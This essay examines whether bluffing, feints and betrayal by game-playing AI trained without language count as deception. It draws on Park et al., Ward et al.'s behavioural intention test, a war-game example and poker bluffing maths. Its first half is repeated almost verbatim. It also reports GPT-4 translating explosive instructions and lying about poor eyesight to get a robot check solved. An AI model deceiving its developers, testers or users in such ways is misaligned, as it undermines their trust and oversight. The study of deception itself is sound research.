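# Bluffing, feints and betrayal by game-playing AI trained without language

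## What would count as deception in a player without language

Game-playing AI is software that chooses moves in a game, usually after training in which it plays many games and adjusts to the results. Researchers have built strong players for games in which contestants hide things from one another or need allies: poker; Stratego, a board game in which neither side can see what the other's pieces are; StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see the parts of the map where they have no units; and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers make and break alliances. People who watched these programs have reported bluffs (playing a weak hidden position as if it were strong), feints (visible movements that draw an opponent's forces away from the real action) and betrayals (attacks on a partner who was relying on the partnership). The programs discussed here neither read nor write natural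 language, and they produce only bets, moves and orders.

A poker program trained without language bets heavily on a worthless hand, and a professional with better cards folds. Has the program deceived the professional? If so, could it also deceive the people who train it, test it and decide what to do with it?

Much of the disagreement about such cases comes from how people define "deception". In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of the term. It helps to distinguish three standards, each stricter than the last. Behavioural deception requires only a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs. Intentional deception requires the deceiver to choose an action for its effect on the target's decision. Strategic deception requires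 the deceiver to represent what the target believes and work out that misleading the target serves a goal.

### How the programs learn to play

Hidden information is any fact about the state of a game that one player knows and another does not. Chess has none, since both players see the whole board. In poker, each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Communications of the ACM explains that a player can profit by betting aggressively with a poor hand, or timidly with an excellent one so that the others stay in and keep paying.

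A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With a pair of kings, for example, a poker policy might give a 90% chance of raising and a 10% chance of matching the bet. The program chooses at random using those probabilities, so it can play the same hand differently on two occasions.

Training maximizes a number called the reward. For Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, the reward was the amount of money won, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Poker Artificial Intelligence with Noam Brown* (2017). Such a reward doesn't measure honesty or what anyone believes, so a chip won with a bluff counts as much as a chip won with four aces.

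In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that throws rock too often soon meets a copy that has shifted towards paper, and it has to shift in turn, without any human needing to point out the weakness.

This shifting can stop at an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to throw each sign a third of the time. On the *Noam Brown* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, uses this game to explain why equilibrium matters so much in poker. In any finite two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, some policy guarantees that its user will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Brown limits this guarantee to two players, and it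 does not hold with three or more.

"Without language" means that the program neither takes in nor produces natural language. It may still have learned from human data, and some of the programs in question began from records of games between people. Human players feint and bluff, so if a program first learned to imitate them, its feints may come partly from that imitation, and one cannot attribute them to the reward alone. The restriction also excludes some famous cases, such as Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, which negotiated with people in written English.

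### Deception as a pattern of behaviour

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Most discussion of these programs now starts from this definition. It requires a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs, and an explanation of that pattern in terms of what the system's training promoted. They wrote it so that it could apply to an AI system without requiring the system to have beliefs or goals.

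The regularity requirement excludes flukes, such as a strange bet caused by a software fault, even if the other players fold. The required link to an outcome excludes mere appearances, such as a white wall that looks red in evening light. A poker program meets both requirements if it bets on weak hands at a steady rate and earns more because opponents mistake some of those bets for signs of strength. Park and colleagues accordingly list the bluffing of Pluribus, a later poker program, alongside reported feints by the StarCraft II program AlphaStar.

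Park and colleagues defend this choice in an appendix. On the traditional account, a liar believes one thing and wants a listener to believe another, and it is controversial whether any present AI system believes or wants anything. They answer that the risk exists however that controversy is resolved. Their examples are hard to dismiss as coincidence, and the false beliefs the systems produce in others are systematically related to something their training rewarded. They think that behavior that would count as deceptive in a human is enough reason to worry.

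That standard is reasonable for an inventory of risks but weak for explanation. It groups a program that works out how to fool a particular opponent with one whose fixed habit happens to fool most opponents, though the two would behave very differently in a new setting. It also requires the victim, but not the deceiver, to have beliefs, which is awkward for self-play, where a program does most of its bluffing against copies of itself.

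Other definitions try to avoid intention by looking at the victim's response. *Domain-independent deception* leaves intention out because intentions are "notoriously hard to establish". It instead calls an act of manipulation deceptive if revealing it makes the target much less likely to go along. A bluff easily meets this test, because the professional would no longer fold if the cards were face up.

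### Belief and intention without a mind to inspect

Most philosophers have required more than a pattern of behaviour. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Philosophers dispute whether deception can be accidental, but many say it cannot and use "mislead" for the accidental cases. A program that only moves pieces cannot lie in the ordinary sense, because lying requires a statement, but deception does not require language. For example, a householder who packs a bag as though for a holiday, in order to catch a thief, deceives without saying anything.

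The difficulty is how to find a purpose in a poker program. Francis Rhys Ward of Imperial College London and several co-authors have proposed a way to do it from behaviour alone. Their setting is the structural causal game, a diagram of a game in which arrows run from chance events and decisions to the things they affect, ending in each player's payoff. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out the resulting definition. A player S deceives a player T about some proposition when three conditions hold:

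- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T has a false belief about the proposition.
- S does not itself believe the proposition.

"Believes" and "intentionally" are defined here by behaviour. A player believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent intended an outcome by asking whether it would have acted differently if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would not have watered them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intended to make them grow. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway,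 but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he foresaw both.

More exactly, a player intends an outcome if some alternative policy would have served the player at least as well had that outcome been guaranteed. The set of guaranteed outcomes must also be as small as possible, or every side effect would count as intended. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) use a closely related definition for games with several players and assume that every player knows the structure of the game.

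### The weak defender who acts strong

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate all this with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The defender knows which; the attacker does not. The defender chooses to hold its ground or to retreat, the attacker sees that choice, and then the attacker strikes or holds back. The attacker earns 1 for striking a weak defender or sparing a strong one, and otherwise nothing. The defender earns 2 if no attack comes, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is holding ground when strong and retreating when weak. Adding these up gives the defender's payoffs:

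| Defender's type and action | Attacker holds back | Attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, holds ground | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, holds ground | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker strikes whenever it sees a retreat and never otherwise. A strong defender holds its ground and gets 3. A weak defender would prefer to retreat, but retreating draws the attack and gets it 1, while holding its ground gets it 2. So the defender does best by always holding its ground. A defender that holds its ground is strong nine times in ten, so the attacker earns 0.9 on average by not striking and 0.1 by striking. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

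When the defender is weak, the attacker holds back, as it would have done if it had seen that the defender was strong. It would have struck if it had seen that the defender was weak. By the behavioural test, then, the attacker falsely believes that the defender is strong.

The test for intention compares the defender's bluffing policy with the honest alternative of holding ground when strong and retreating when weak. The bluffing policy earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. The honest one earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because the retreats bring attacks. If the attacker were guaranteed to hold back whatever it saw, the honest policy would earn 3.0 and beat the bluff. The defender's only reason to prefer the bluff was to prevent the attack, so it intended to do so. Under the rule about the smallest set, this intention covers only the cases where the defender is weak. Guaranteeing peace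 in those cases is enough to make the honest policy better, since both policies do the same thing in the others.

The remaining condition is that the defender does not believe it is strong. A defender that holds its ground whatever its type does not let its type affect its conduct, so on the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. It therefore meets the condition, but it would also meet it when it was strong. Some philosophers would accept that a lack of belief is enough for deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with no opinion on whether a bridge is safe, who persuades a woman that it is; if the bridge is in fact dangerous, then on one proposed definition he has deceived her. Even so, this is a weaker form of deception than knowing the truth and hiding it.

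The attacker assigns a probability of 0.9 to the defender being strong, both before the game and afterwards. By bluffing, the defender withholds the retreat that would have corrected this false impression, without creating a new one. The bluff counts as deception under definitions that include keeping somebody in a false belief, as several in the philosophical literature do, but not under a definition that requires a new false belief.

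### How far the behavioural test reaches

Sahbane and colleagues trained a defender by a minimal form of trial and error against an attacker with a fixed policy. When there was no restriction on what the defender could learn, it learned the bluff. The researchers also wrote a procedure that checks a given policy for deception by running through every possible setting of the game. The war game has two settings. No-limit poker has about 10^160 different situations, according to Software Engineering Daily, and Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive checking might become intractable in larger games.

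For bigger systems, researchers have to change the environment and watch how the agent responds. Ward and colleagues apply their test to agents that other researchers had trained, without language, on CoinRun, a video game whose goal is to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent still carried on to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with the coin in varied places did change course, and Ward and colleagues attribute to them the intention to get it. The two kinds of agent would have looked alike before the coin was moved, and the same could be true of two programs that bluff.

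The test has weaknesses, several of which its authors acknowledge. It ascribes intention to anything that adapts, which includes a great many systems. It matches a fuller definition of intention, based on the agent's own picture of the world, only if the agent would respond optimally to every change in its environment. The change used in the test must also affect only the outcome in question. For example, Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4, a language model, would translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the added sentence alerted the model to what the text was about, or shifted it from being helpful to being cautious.

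The formal definition applies to a system that supplies a suitable policy for every altered version of its environment, and a fully trained poker policy may not do this. If the game is rigged so that the opponent folds whatever the program does, the unchanged program will keep betting weak hands at its old rate. A policy retrained in the rigged game would not need those bets. In that case, the capacity to adapt, which is the basis for attributing intention, belongs to the policy and the training process together. Programs that recompute their policy during play can more plausibly be said to have this capacity themselves.

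### Working out that deception pays

Park and colleagues use the name "strategists" only for systems that deceive because they have reasoned that doing so promotes a goal. They treat this as the paradigm of deception. Every example they list under it works through text, such as language models lying in social games or GPT-4 claiming poor eyesight to persuade a worker to solve a website's robot check. They put the programs for poker and StarCraft II under another heading.

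*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes two kinds of deception by how the agent learns to deceive. In model-free deception, the agent learns by trial and error that certain actions work. In model-based deception, the agent has a model of how others draw inferences and acts to influence those inferences. According to the paper, most work on deceptive AI relies on model-free deception. Even the Go program AlphaGo falls into this category, because it simulated its opponent's moves by self-play and had no separate model of the opponent.

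Two weak defenders in the war game could both hold their ground, and look identical, for different reasons. One has stopped retreating because it was attacked when it retreated in the past. The other calculates that the attacker will mistake a firm stand for strength. Their behaviour should differ if the attacker can plainly see that they are weak, in a way that never came up in training. The calculating defender should stop bluffing at once, since there is no longer a false belief to exploit, while the other should keep holding its ground until losses teach it otherwise. Programs that compute, during a hand, how likely each of their possible holdings looks to the opponent fall somewhere between the two. They represent something very like an opponent's belief, though nothing in the program has to label it as one.

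### Two objections

Many people will say that none of this is deception unless the player has a conscious mind, and that a bluffing program is no more deceitful than a loaded die. Noam Brown has said something similar about his own work. ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I’m neither shaken nor stirred* quotes him as saying that when the bot bluffs "it doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest", because bluffing is simply how to make the most money.

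In their appendix, Park and colleagues reply that their definition never required mental states, and that AI systems may have them if functionalism is right. Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On one version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the best evidence that a system has beliefs and desires is that we cannot explain its behaviour without them. A stricter version also requires inner representations with the right content and causal powers, and Park and colleagues grant that AI systems would not so readily qualify as having beliefs under it.

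This second reply was written mainly for chatbots, and it seems to me weaker for a card-playing program.

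## What would count as deception in a player without language

Game-playing AI is software that chooses moves in a game, usually after long training in which it plays many games and adjusts to the results. The best-known programs play chess and Go. Researchers have also built strong players for games in which contestants hide information or need allies: poker; Stratego, a board game in which neither side can see what the other's pieces are; StarCraft II, a video game that hides the parts of the map where a player has no units; and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers make and break alliances. People who watched these programs have reported bluffs (playing a weak hidden position the way one would usually play a strong one), feints (visible movements that draw an opponent's forces away from the real action) and betrayals (attacks on a partner who was relying on the partnership). The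 programs covered here use no natural language and produce only bets, moves and orders.

If a poker program trained without language bets heavily on a worthless hand and a professional with better cards folds, has the program deceived him? If it has, could it also deceive the developers who train it, test it and decide what to do with it?

Much of the disagreement about such cases comes from different meanings of "deception". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of the term. It can refer to three standards, each requiring more of the deceiver than the one before. Behavioural deception requires only a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs and serves some end other than truth. Intentional deception requires an action chosen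 for its effect on the target's decision. Strategic deception requires the deceiver to represent what its target believes and work out that misleading the target serves a goal.

### How the programs learn to play

Hidden information is any fact about the state of a game that one player knows and another does not. Chess has none, since both players see the whole board. In poker, each player holds cards that the others cannot see. According to Communications of the ACM, a player can profit from this by betting aggressively with a poor hand, or timidly with an excellent one so that the others stay in and keep paying.

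A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a poker policy might have the program raise 90% of the time with a pair of kings and match the bet the other 10%. The program chooses at random with those probabilities, so it can play the same hand differently on different occasions.

The reward is the number that training maximizes. For Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, it was the amount of money won, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Poker Artificial Intelligence with Noam Brown* (2017). Such a reward doesn't measure honesty or what anyone believes, so a chip won with a bluff counts as much as a chip won with four aces.

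In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself, without needing a human to point out its weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that throws rock too often soon meets a copy that has started throwing more paper, and has to adjust its own play.

Such shifting can stop at an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, this means both players throw each sign a third of the time. In the *Noam Brown* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, uses this game to explain why equilibrium matters in poker. In any finite two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, some policy guarantees that its user will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Brown limits the guarantee to two players, since it does not hold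 with three or more.

"Without language" here means that the system neither receives nor produces natural language. It may still have learned from human data, and some of the programs in question began by training on records of games between people. If a program first learned to imitate human players, who feint and bluff, its own feints may come partly from that imitation, so we can't assume that training for reward produced them. The restriction also excludes some famous cases, such as Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, which negotiated with people in written English.

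### Deception as a pattern of behaviour

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. An AI system meets this definition if it regularly behaves in ways that tend to create false beliefs and this pattern can be explained by what its training promoted. They worded the definition so that it does not require the system to have beliefs or goals.

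The definition's requirement of regularity excludes flukes. A program that makes one strange bet because of a software fault has not deceived anybody, even if its opponents fold. The required link to an outcome excludes mere appearances, such as a white wall that looks red in evening light. A poker program meets both requirements if it bets on weak hands at a steady rate and earns more because opponents take some of those bets as signs of strong hands. Park and colleagues list the bluffing of Pluribus, a later poker program, beside reported feints by the StarCraft II program AlphaStar.

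Park and colleagues defend this choice in an appendix. On the traditional account, a liar believes one thing and wants a listener to believe another, and it is controversial whether any present AI system believes or wants anything. They argue that the risk does not depend on how that controversy is resolved. Behavior that would count as deceptive in a human is, they think, enough reason to worry.

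That is a reasonable standard for an inventory of risks, but a weak one for explanation. It groups a program that works out how to fool a particular opponent with one whose fixed habit happens to fool most opponents, though the two could behave very differently in a new setting. It also requires the victim, but not the deceiver, to have beliefs, which is awkward for self-play, where a program bluffs against copies of itself.

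A definition of deception can also avoid intention by looking at the victim's response. *Domain-independent deception* leaves intentions out because they are "notoriously hard to establish", and counts manipulation as deceptive if revealing it makes the target much less likely to go along. A bluff easily meets this test, because the professional would no longer fold after seeing the bluffer's cards.

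### Belief and intention without a mind to inspect

Philosophers have mostly required more than a pattern of behavior. Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Philosophers dispute whether one can deceive by accident, but many say one cannot, and use "mislead" for the accidental cases. Lying requires a statement, so a program that only moves pieces cannot lie in the ordinary sense. Deception does not require language. For example, a householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as though for a holiday, in order to catch him.

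The difficulty is how to find a purpose in a poker program. Francis Rhys Ward of Imperial College London and several co-authors have proposed a way to do it from behaviour alone. Their setting is the structural causal game, a diagram of a game in which arrows run from chance events and decisions to the things they affect, ending in each player's payoff. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out the resulting definition. A player S deceives a player T about some proposition when three conditions hold:

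- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T has a false belief about the proposition.
- S does not itself believe the proposition.

"Believes" and "intentionally" are defined by behaviour. A player believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tests for intention by considering whether an agent would still have acted if the outcome had been certain anyway. Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have wanted the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway, but not if he had been certain to get the money anyway. He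 therefore intended to get the payout but not to destroy the car, even though he foresaw both.

More exactly, a player intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed, some alternative policy would have served the player at least as well. The set of guaranteed outcomes must also be as small as possible, or every side effect would count as intended. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related definition for games with several players and assumes that every player knows the structure of the game.

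### The weak defender who acts strong

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate all this with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The defender knows which; the attacker does not. The defender chooses to hold its ground or to retreat, the attacker sees that choice, and then the attacker strikes or holds back. The attacker earns 1 for striking a weak defender or sparing a strong one, and otherwise nothing. The defender earns 2 if no attack comes, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is holding ground when strong and retreating when weak. Adding these up gives the defender's payoffs:

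| Defender's type and action | Attacker holds back | Attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, holds ground | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, holds ground | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker strikes if and only if it sees the defender retreat. A strong defender holds its ground and gets 3. A weak defender would prefer to retreat, but retreating draws the attack and earns it 1, while holding its ground earns it 2. The defender therefore does best by always holding its ground. The attacker can't do better either, because a defender that holds its ground is strong nine times in ten, so not striking earns the attacker 0.9 on average and striking earns it 0.1. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

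When the defender is weak, the attacker still holds back, as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong. It would have struck if it had seen that the defender was weak. By the behavioural test, it therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.

The test for intention compares the defender's bluffing policy with an honest one, which holds ground when strong and retreats when weak. The bluffing policy earns an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The honest one earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because retreats bring attacks. If the attacker were certain to hold back whatever it saw, the honest policy would earn 3.0 and beat the bluff. The defender's only reason to prefer the bluff was therefore to prevent the attack, so it intended to prevent the attack. By the rule about the smallest set, the intention was specifically to prevent attacks when the defender was weak. Guaranteeing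 the attacker's restraint in those cases is enough to make the honest policy better, since both policies do the same thing when the defender is strong.

The remaining condition, that the defender does not believe it is strong, is met in an odd way. If a defender holds its ground whatever its type, its type does not affect its conduct, so on the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. It therefore does not believe that it is strong, even when it is. Some philosophers would accept this as enough for deception, though it is a weaker kind of deception than knowing the truth and hiding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe but convinces a woman that it is. If the bridge is in fact dangerous, he has deceived her on one proposed definition.

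Before the game, the attacker thought the defender was strong with probability 0.9, and the bluff did not change that. The defender merely avoided the retreat that would have corrected the attacker's false impression. This is deception under definitions that include keeping somebody in a false belief, as several in the philosophical literature do, but not under definitions that require a new false belief.

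### How far the behavioural test reaches

Sahbane and colleagues also trained a defender in the war game, using a minimal form of trial and error against an attacker with a fixed policy. With no restriction on what it could learn, the defender learned the bluff. They also wrote a procedure that checks a given policy for deception by running through every possible setting of the game, of which the war game has two. They acknowledge that exhaustive checking might become intractable in larger problems. No-limit poker has about 10^160 different situations, by Software Engineering Daily's count.

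For bigger systems, researchers have to change the environment and watch what the agent does. Ward and colleagues apply their test to agents that other researchers had trained, without language, on CoinRun, a video game whose goal is to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent still carried on to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with the coin in varied places did change course, and Ward and colleagues attribute to them the intention to get it. The two kinds of agent would have looked much alike before the coin was moved, and the same could be true of two programs that bluff.

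Ward and colleagues name several weaknesses in the test. It may ascribe intention too broadly, to anything that adapts. Their proof that it matches the fuller sense of intention, which depends on the agent's own picture of the world, assumes an agent that would respond optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only for a gain. Real systems only approximate this. The test also requires a change that affects only the outcome in question. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues see two explanations. The added words may have alerted the model to what the text was about, in which case it had not intended to teach him, or they may have changed how it weighed being helpful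 against being harmless, in which case the test's conclusion might stand.

The formal definition is difficult to apply to game programs because it requires something that supplies a policy for every altered version of the environment, and a finished poker policy may not do this. If the game were changed so that the opponent always folded, but the program were left as it was, it would keep betting weak hands as often as before. If the program were retrained in the altered game, those bets would be unnecessary under its new policy. In that case, the capacity to adapt, which is the basis for ascribing intention, belongs to the policy and the training process together. Programs that recompute their policy during play can more plausibly be said to have this capacity themselves.

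### Working out that deception pays

Park and colleagues call systems "strategists" when they deceive because they have reasoned that doing so can promote a goal, and they treat this as the paradigm case of deception. All their examples of strategists deceive through text, including language models that lie in social games and GPT-4, which persuaded a worker to solve a website's robot check by claiming poor eyesight. They list the programs for poker and StarCraft II under another heading.

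*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes two kinds of deception by how the agent learns. In model-free deception, the agent learns by trial and error that certain actions are rewarded. In model-based deception, it learns to target the inferences that others make. According to the paper, most work on deceptive AI relies on the model-free kind. Even the ruses of the Go program AlphaGo count as model-free, because it simulated its opponent's moves by self-play and had no explicit model of the opponent.

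Two weak defenders in the war game could both hold their ground, and look identical, for different reasons. One stopped retreating because it was attacked when it retreated in the past, while the other calculates that the attacker will mistake a firm stand for strength. Their behaviour should differ if the attacker can plainly see the defender's weakness, in a way that never came up in training. The second defender should give up the pretence at once, since the attacker no longer has a false belief to exploit, while the first should hold its ground until losses teach it otherwise. Poker programs that compute, during a hand, how likely each of their possible holdings looks to an opponent fall somewhere between the two. They represent something very like an opponent's belief, but they may use it only as one more quantity in calculating expected chips.

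### Two objections

Many people will say that a program without a mind can't deceive, and that one that bluffs is no more deceitful than a loaded die. Noam Brown has said something close to this about his own work. ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I’m neither shaken nor stirred* quotes him as saying that when the bot bluffs "it doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest", because bluffing is just the way to make the most money.

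Park and colleagues reply in their appendix that their definition never required mental states, and that AI systems may have them if functionalism is right. Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On one version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the best evidence that a system has beliefs and desires is that they explain its behaviour better than anything else does. A stricter version also requires inner representations with the right content and causal powers, and Park and colleagues grant that AI systems would not so readily count as having beliefs under it.

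The functionalist reply is weaker for a card-playing program than for the chatbots that Park and colleagues mostly discuss. We can explain a poker program's bet on a worthless hand by the fact that a policy that includes such bets earns more, and describing what the program wants the opponent to think adds little to this explanation. But Brown's remark does not show that such a bet is not deception, since many human card players also do not regard a bluff as dishonest, yet they bluff to get an opponent to fold.

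The other objection is that a bluff does not deceive, whatever kind of mind the program has, because everyone who sits down to poker knows that players bluff and has accepted it. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that one cannot lie to a person who has consented to hear untruths, since that person has given up the right that a lie violates. The philosopher Thomas Carson similarly argues that two hardened negotiators do not lie when they misstate their limits, because each knows that the other routinely does this and neither vouches for the truth of what he says. But both arguments concern lying and depend on what a speaker owes a listener, whereas deception depends on what the target ends up believing. The professional who folded had agreed to face bluffs, but he could still be deceived because he did not know which bets were bluffs.

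A stronger version of the objection is that a player at equilibrium has no false belief. The attacker in the war game knows the defender's policy and correctly puts the chance that the defender is strong at 0.9. Under the test of exposure, telling the attacker that weak defenders always hold their ground changes nothing, but telling it that this defender is weak makes it attack. The attacker therefore understands the game but still acts on a mistake about the defender it faces. This lowers its average payoff to 0.9, from the 1 it would earn every time against an honest defender. Someone who counts only a wrong estimate of the odds as a false belief can still reject the word "deception", but would then have to reject it for much expert bluffing between humans too.

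Agreed rules affect how much harm a bluff does more than whether it counts as deception. Starace and colleagues put deception at the lowest end of their risk scale when it happens in a bounded environment and the participants know about it beforehand. That ranking depends on who knows about the deception. Poker players have accepted that their opponents may mislead them, but an engineer who reads a program's test results to find out what it has learned has not accepted this.

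## Why maximizing winnings leads to bluffing in small poker games

A program trained only to win chips will learn to bluff in most forms of poker, and a very small game shows why. Suppose the pot holds P chips and one bet remains. The bettor has either a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and only he knows which. He can check or bet b chips. If he checks, the better hand takes the pot. If he bets, the opponent either folds and gives up the pot or calls by matching the bet.

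Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* gives an example from five-card stud, where each player has one hidden card. One player shows a five, six, seven and eight, and the other shows a pair of kings. The first player wins if his hidden card is a four or a nine, which completes a straight, and otherwise loses.

If the bettor bets only his winning hands, an opponent who knows this will always fold. If he bets too many losing hands, the opponent will always call. Somewhere between these extremes, calling and folding are equally good for the opponent. Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins P + b against a bluff and loses b against a winning hand, so it breaks even when q(P + b) = (1 − q)b. This gives

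q = b / (P + 2b).

The opponent's calling rate, c, follows in the same way. A bluff wins P if he folds and loses b if he calls. It therefore breaks even, which is also what the bettor gets by checking a losing hand, when (1 − c)P = cb. This gives

c = P / (P + b).

If the opponent called less often than this, the bettor should bet every losing hand, and if he called more often, the bettor should bet none of them. At these two rates, the policies form an equilibrium. For a pot of 100 chips, and a bettor who has the winning hand one time in four, the results are:

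| | Bet of 100 | Bet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets that are bluffs | 33.3% | 49.8% |
| How often the opponent calls | 50% | 1.0% |
| How often the bettor bets a losing hand | 16.7% | 33.0% |
| Bettor's average winnings from the hand | 37.5 | 49.8 |

*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* also gives a bluffing rate of one in six for a pot-sized bet. When a player bets 10,000 chips to win 100, the opponent risks 10,000 by calling and gives up only 100 by folding, so the bet is less reckless than it looks. Libratus became known for bets much larger than the pot.

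A player who never bluffed would average only 25 chips against an opponent who knew it, because he would win the pot one time in four and never get a call. Bluffs only break even, but they raise the player's average winnings by forcing the opponent to call some of his winning bets.

Bluffing can be even more frequent when another bet is still to come. Ferguson and Ferguson also solve the game with two rounds of pot-sized bets. With the same one-in-four chance of a winning hand, their formulas imply that the bettor should bet five-twelfths of his losing hands in the first round and, if called, bet again with two-fifths of those. More than half of his first-round bets are then bluffs, and his average winnings rise to 56.25 chips. If only one pot-sized bet is allowed and the bettor has a winning hand at least two-thirds of the time, he should bet every hand and the opponent should always fold.

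### Von Neumann's and Kuhn's poker

Mathematicians knew that bluffing could be optimal long before programs could play poker well. John von Neumann analysed a simplified poker in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. The first player may check or bet, and the second may call or fold if the first bets.

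Ferguson and Ferguson calculate in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* that, when the bet is the size of the pot, the first player should bet with any number above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with everything in between. The low bets are bluffs, and they make up a third of all his bets, as in the smaller game. He has to bluff with his worst hands because a middling hand might win if he checks, whereas almost any bluff will lose if the opponent calls.

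In this solution the first player does not randomize, since he always bets the lowest numbers. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this equilibrium disappears if the player can choose among many bet sizes. In the modified solution, the player bluffs at random with low hands.

Harold Kuhn reduced poker to three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in one chip and draws a card. The first player can pass or bet one more chip, and the second can then do the same. If the first player passes and the second bets, the first gets another turn. After a bet, passing means folding and betting means calling. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn remarked that people generally thought psychological aspects such as bluffing put poker beyond mathematical analysis. He then found every optimal policy for his version.

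The second player has only one optimal policy. After a pass, he always bets with a 3 and bets a third of the time with a 1. An opponent holding a 2 therefore faces one bluff in every four bets, which is what the formula gives for a bet of one chip into a pot of two. The first player has a range of optimal policies. He can bet a 3 as often as he likes, provided he bets a 1 a third as often and adjusts how often he calls with a 2. He can therefore bluff with a 1 anywhere from never to a third of the time, and he loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand whatever he chooses.

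Maximizing winnings therefore does not require every player to bluff, and whether bluffing is profitable depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn found that bluffing disappears from his game when the bet is twice the initial stake. A player bluffing with a 1 would then profit only if his opponent folded more than half the time, but half the time the opponent has the 3 and calls.

### How a program finds the bluff

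Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, finds such policies by repeated play. Regret is the difference between what an action would have earned and what the player earned. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. If you throw rock against paper, you lose a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so your regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. You choose your next throw in proportion to these regrets, with a one-third chance of paper and a two-thirds chance of scissors. After every throw, you add the new regrets to the old ones and treat negative totals as zero.

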